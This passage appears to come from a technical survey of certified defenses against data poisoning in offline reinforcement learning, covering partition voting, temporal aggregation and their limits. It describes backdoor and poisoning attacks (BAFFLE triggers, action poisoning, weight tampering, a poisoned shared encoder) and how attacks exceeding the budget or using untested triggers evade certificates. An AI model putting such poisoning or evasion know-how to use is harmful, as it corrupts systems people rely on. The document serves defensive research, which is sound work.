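Fang and colleagues split the agents into groups, and each group trains its own global policy. Within a group, the server combines updates with a rule that resists outliers, such as the median or the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. To act, the system runs all the global policies and combines their choices. In an example with six agents in three groups, two policies choose "up" and one chooses "down".

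For continuous actions, the system takes the geometric median of the proposed actions, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. It treats an action with several components, such as steering and acceleration, as one point instead of taking a separate median for each component.

Since each agent belongs to only one group, a hostile agent can corrupt at most one global policy, however much bad data it uses. Partition voting relies on the same counting argument, with trajectories instead of agents. In the example with three groups, a single corrupted policy could still reverse the vote. More groups would allow a larger margin, but each group would have fewer agents to learn from and fewer honest updates to outweigh a hostile one.

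### Distance from the best policy

Older theoretical work on corrupted logs compares the learned policy with the best possible policy, not with the one that clean data would have produced. Wu and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Zhang and colleagues that modifies least-squares value iteration, a standard algorithm, to resist corruption. Its guarantee is probabilistic and assumes a linear Markov decision process, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. Liu and colleagues place a 2023 paper by Ye and colleagues in the same tradition. Ye's paper allows more general ways of representing value estimates and considers corruption during data collection.

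Such results typically show how the gap to the best policy grows with the amount of corruption. They can explain why one algorithm should resist poisoning better than another, and they address a weakness of certificates, which can give a high threshold to a policy that performs badly even without poisoning. But Liu and colleagues point out that these bounds are usually asymptotic, so they give a rate of growth without the constants. A developer with a particular log and a set of trained networks can't use them to calculate a number such as 48.5.

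## Attacks the certificates do not cover

In the ethics statement of *COPA*, Wu and colleagues say that their guarantee holds only if an attack changes a bounded number of training trajectories. They warn users not to trust it blindly when an attacker can change many trajectories or modify the training algorithm. Their definitions also assume that the environment is clean when the policy runs. A developer has to check these conditions separately, because the calculation gives the same threshold whether or not they hold.

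### More poison than the budget allows

*BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) altered 10% of the transitions in logs for three simulated robots and a driving task to plant a backdoor. A policy with the backdoor behaves normally until a chosen signal, the trigger, appears in its observations. The trigger was three numbers in a robot's readings or a patch covering less than 1% of the car's camera image. Across nine offline algorithms, the average return fell by only 3.4% without the trigger, but by 47% to 65%, depending on the task, when the trigger appeared for 20 steps. Further training on clean data repaired little of the damage.

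The 7% that Liu and colleagues report for noisy training is a share of trajectories, so it is not directly comparable to 10% of transitions. Gong and colleagues picked single transitions at random, which spreads the changes over nearly the whole log. The table shows how much this spread matters in a log of 1,000 trajectories with 1,000 steps each, about the size of one of their robot logs.

| Altered steps | Where they are | Trajectories affected | Poisoning size |
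|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (10%) | Single steps at random | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 100,000 (10%) | Whole trajectories | 100 | 200 |
| 10,000 (1%) | Five-step sequences at random | about 865 | about 1,730 |
| 10,000 (1%) | One continuous stretch | at most 11 | at most 22 |

With 50 partitions, no threshold can exceed 25, so the certificates can cover only the attack in the last row. Counting transitions doesn't help much against the attack in the first row, because the highest average transition threshold that Liu and colleagues report for DQN in Freeway is 160, in a log of two million transitions.

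The attack in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* alters much less data. It changes 1% of the steps, mostly in five-step sequences, and keeps each change within 5% of the original values. Average returns over four tasks still fell by 83% to 90%, depending on what the attacker knew. The attack does not choose the sequences at random, so it may affect fewer trajectories than the third row suggests, but probably still far more than 25 trajectories.

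In another test, the attacker could change only 1% of the log, in consecutive steps, and the return in a walking task fell by 70%. If those steps form one stretch, as in the last row, a vote of 47 to 3 would guarantee the action at a state. A certificate may therefore cover a damaging attack if the changes are concentrated in a few trajectories.

More recent attacks are harder to place on this scale. The attack in *Reward-Free Action Poisoning in Offline RL via Conditional Shapley Value Estimation* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) changes only the recorded actions and doesn't need access to the rewards. It cut one algorithm's score on a hopping robot from 106.8 to 23.4. The paper doesn't give a poisoning rate, but altering randomly chosen actions cut the score to 31.5, which suggests that a large share of the actions was altered.

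*Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Qiu, Zhao and Li, 2025) limits the total size of all changes instead of their number. It reports losses of up to about 80%, but this limit can't be converted into a poisoning size because tiny changes to every trajectory could fit within it.

The experiments described here attacked single policies in tasks with continuous actions, so they don't show how well a group of voting subpolicies would resist such attacks. The closest evidence is Wang and Feizi's test on image classifiers, in which 16 voting classifiers resisted a one-pixel trigger far better than a larger one.

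More partitions or noisier training can raise the certified budget enough to cover some larger attacks. For example, an attacker who can only add trajectories would need 100 of them to insert 100,000 poisoned steps, which is a poisoning size of 100. Certifying against that would take at least 200 partitions, each with only about five original trajectories. A larger budget can't help if the attacker controls the whole log, and the attackers that Gong and colleagues consider include the people who publish the dataset. A developer could reduce this risk by getting checksums, short codes that reveal any edit, directly from the original collectors.

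### One source, thousands of trajectories

Measuring an attack by the number of forged trajectories makes sense only if each one takes the attacker some effort. Someone who takes over one contributor's account may be able to upload 2,000 forged trajectories as easily as ten. A trajectory hash would spread them over all 50 partitions, and a certificate that covers 2,000 forged trajectories would require at least 4,000 partitions.

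Partitioning by contributor account would put all 2,000 forgeries in the same partition, so they could change at most one vote. The same limit would apply if an account replaced its entire history.

The drawbacks of partitioning by source depend on how many sources there are and how much they differ. With a log from three hospitals, only three subpolicies can vote, so the highest possible threshold is 1, even if all three agree. If one contributor supplied 30% of a driving log, one subpolicy would learn from at least 30% of the data but still have one vote.

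Hashing by account can also leave many subpolicies without examples of situations that few contributors encounter. Suppose only 20 contributors drive in a town with trams, and they have recorded thousands of tram encounters. Hashing by trajectory would give every subpolicy examples of trams, but hashing by account would put those contributors' data in about 17 of the 50 partitions on average, leaving the other 33 subpolicies with no examples.

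One attacker may also pose as many users, as Wang and Feizi point out in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023). Instead of limiting the number of poisoned items, they propose limiting an attack's earliness, which is how long before the end of data collection it began, and its duration, which is the time from the first poisoned item to the last. Within those limits, the attacker may insert or remove any number of items.

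This works only if attackers can't set the timestamps. They may choose when to upload, or block a genuine upload and resubmit it later, but they must not be able to make new data look old. For a driving log, the firm's server would have to record when each trajectory arrived, since a hacked car could report a false date.

Temporal aggregation is a proposed defense in which the developer trains a new model each period on data from the last $n$ periods, and the latest $k$ models vote. An attack that lasts $\tau$ periods can affect at most $\tau + n - 1$ of these models, and one that began $\tau$ periods ago can affect only the newest $\tau$.

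Suppose a firm trains one driving subpolicy on each month's data and lets the latest 24 vote. At a crossing, the 18 oldest vote to brake and the six newest vote to hold speed, with ties going to braking. An attack that began 12 months ago could control the 12 newest votes, but six of those are already for holding speed. Changing the other six would produce a 12–12 tie, so the car would still brake. An attack that could strike at any time might instead target months whose subpolicies all vote to brake. Changing six of those votes would produce the same tie, and changing a seventh would make the car hold speed. The certificate therefore covers an earliness of 12 months but a duration of only six.

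Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 news headlines from 2012 to 2017, using past months to predict the category of each new headline. With 24 monthly voters, it certified a sizable share of the predictions against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. The best model without voting was right only 54% of the time, so the task was hard even with clean data.

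Retraining takes little compute because each month requires only one new model. The main drawbacks are outdated data and narrow coverage. For world news, a model trained on the latest month was 59% accurate, while one trained on the latest 12 months was only 26% accurate. A driving subpolicy trained only on July data would have no examples of snow. Training each subpolicy on a full year would fix that, but an attack on one month of data could then affect 12 voters.

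A larger trajectory budget cannot replace either method, because each changes the unit that the budget counts. But the proof still relies on counting votes, so COPA-SEARCH could also compute a return bound in which $K$ is the number of hostile accounts or, if each subpolicy uses one month's data, the number of poisoned months.

### Tampering outside the log

*TrojanTO* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) classifies backdoor attacks by whether the attacker poisons the dataset before training, interferes with the training loop, or alters the finished model. It studies the last kind in models that choose actions based on a sequence of past states, actions and target returns. The attack uses only 0.3% of the trajectories, but this figure isn't comparable with a certified share of the log because the attacker uses those trajectories to adjust the model's weights directly. The attacker doesn't need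 access to the original training data.

Voting also gives some protection against an intruder who edits subpolicy weights, because the proof doesn't depend on why a subpolicy changed. A PARL threshold of 7 covers any seven corrupted subpolicies. To benefit from this, the developer would have to train and store the subpolicies on separate machines. Intruders who reach a machine that holds all 50 subpolicies, or the program that counts the votes, aren't limited to seven, and a larger poisoning budget wouldn't stop them.

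Because training must be repeatable, an auditor with the same partition, code and seed can check for such tampering by retraining a subpolicy and comparing the weights. An intruder must alter at least 8 subpolicies to change an action with a threshold of 7. If 8 of 50 are altered, retraining 5 chosen at random has a 60% chance of including at least one of them, and retraining 15 has a 96% chance. This check can't reveal malicious code that was there from the start, because the auditor would run the same code. Finding such code requires a code review or a second, independently written version.

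A shared pretrained encoder can also corrupt every vote if its own training data are poisoned. In the headline test above, all of the monthly classifiers use the pretrained language model RoBERTa, so the guarantee covers poisoned headlines but not poisoning of RoBERTa's training text.

A developer could limit the damage by using several encoders. If ten encoders each serve five of the 50 subpolicies, one corrupted encoder can change at most five votes. A threshold of 20 would then cover one corrupted encoder and 15 poisoned trajectories, or two corrupted encoders and ten poisoned trajectories. This helps only if the encoders fail independently, which is doubtful if they all learned from the same public images.

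A corrupted simulator affects only the return bound. If someone removes the simulator's collision penalty, a larger $K$ doesn't help, because it adds branches to the search tree without correcting the rewards along them. A developer could compare the simulator with trusted recordings, or compute the bound in two independently built simulators and take the smaller of the two results, which is valid if at least one simulator is accurate.

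### Triggers and thresholds

Partition voting can protect against backdoors, but only at states where the developer has counted the votes. Suppose a car meets a crossing with a sticker on the sign, and the votes at that exact observation, sticker included, give a threshold of 20. If an attacker made at most 20 changes to the log, the poisoning can't have changed the car's response to the sticker.

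The guarantee compares two training sets for the same observation, not the observation with and without the sticker. A policy trained on clean data might also misread the sign, and the certificate would then guarantee the wrong action. Wang and Feizi note in their study of image classifiers that, for partition voting to protect against a trigger, the trigger must not work without poisoned training data.

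A threshold calculated at the same crossing without the sticker does not protect the car when the sticker is present. Suppose 45 of 50 subpolicies vote to brake at the ordinary crossing and five vote to hold speed. If braking wins ties, the threshold is 20 forged trajectories. Nobody has tested the crossing with the sticker, where the clean vote would be 30 to 20 for braking and the threshold would be 5. An attacker who inserts six forged trajectories might change that vote to 24 for braking and 26 for holding speed. The car would then hold speed when the sticker appears, but still brake at every ordinary crossing, as the certificate guarantees.

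The car could calculate the threshold at every step while driving, and slow down or hand control to a simpler system if the threshold falls below the assumed poisoning size. This would flag the crossing with the sticker even if nobody knew about the trigger in advance. But false alarms could be frequent. The average PARL threshold for DQN in the Highway simulator was only about 7, so a car that assumed a poisoning size of 20 would use its fallback much of the time.

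A high threshold at a triggered state can also be misleading if the attack exceeds the budget. An attack like the one in *BAFFLE* could poison all 50 partitions and produce a unanimous vote to accelerate. The threshold would be at least 24, but it doesn't measure how many changes the attacker actually made, which could be more than that.

A trigger's duration may matter for voting rules that pool votes over time. Gong and colleagues found that one trigger lasting 20 steps did more harm than 20 one-step triggers spaced 50 steps apart. If TPARL used a window of four states, a one-step trigger would be present for only a quarter of the votes, and the earlier votes might outweigh those, while a four-step trigger would be present for every vote in the window.

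The return bound assumes a clean environment, so the usual search doesn't include triggered states. A developer who can list the possible triggers can extend PARL's search to include them. At each state, the search would follow every action an attacker could cause with or without a trigger. The resulting bound would hold whenever the triggers appeared, provided they changed only what the policy sees. It might be much lower than the usual bound, and it wouldn't cover triggers missing from the list.

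### Perturbed observations and opponents that adapt

An attacker who can change observations may not need to poison the log. For example, a small change to the camera image might make a policy trained on a clean log accelerate. This attack exploits how the networks respond to similar images, which a limit on poisoning does not constrain. Defending against it requires a different guarantee, such as the certificates against tampered observations in *CROP* or *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*.

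Under PARL, the two kinds of guarantee could be combined. Suppose the threshold at a clean image is 20, and a separate certificate shows that no allowed change to the image can alter the votes of more than eight clean subpolicies. An attack that combines 12 poisoned trajectories with a changed image can then alter at most 20 votes, so the action stays the same. The main difficulty is proving that so few subpolicies would change their votes, which requires analyzing the networks.

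A return bound computed with fixed traffic no longer applies when an opponent adapts to the policy. For example, another driver might learn that the car hesitates at one junction and exploit this. The threshold calculated at each state the car encounters still holds, because it depends only on the votes, but the opponent may steer the car toward states where the thresholds are low.

The search could treat the opponent's moves as extra branches and take the lowest return over all of them. If the car has two possible actions at each step and the opponent has three, ten steps produce about 60 million paths. Even then, the bound would cover only the moves the developer included in the simulator.
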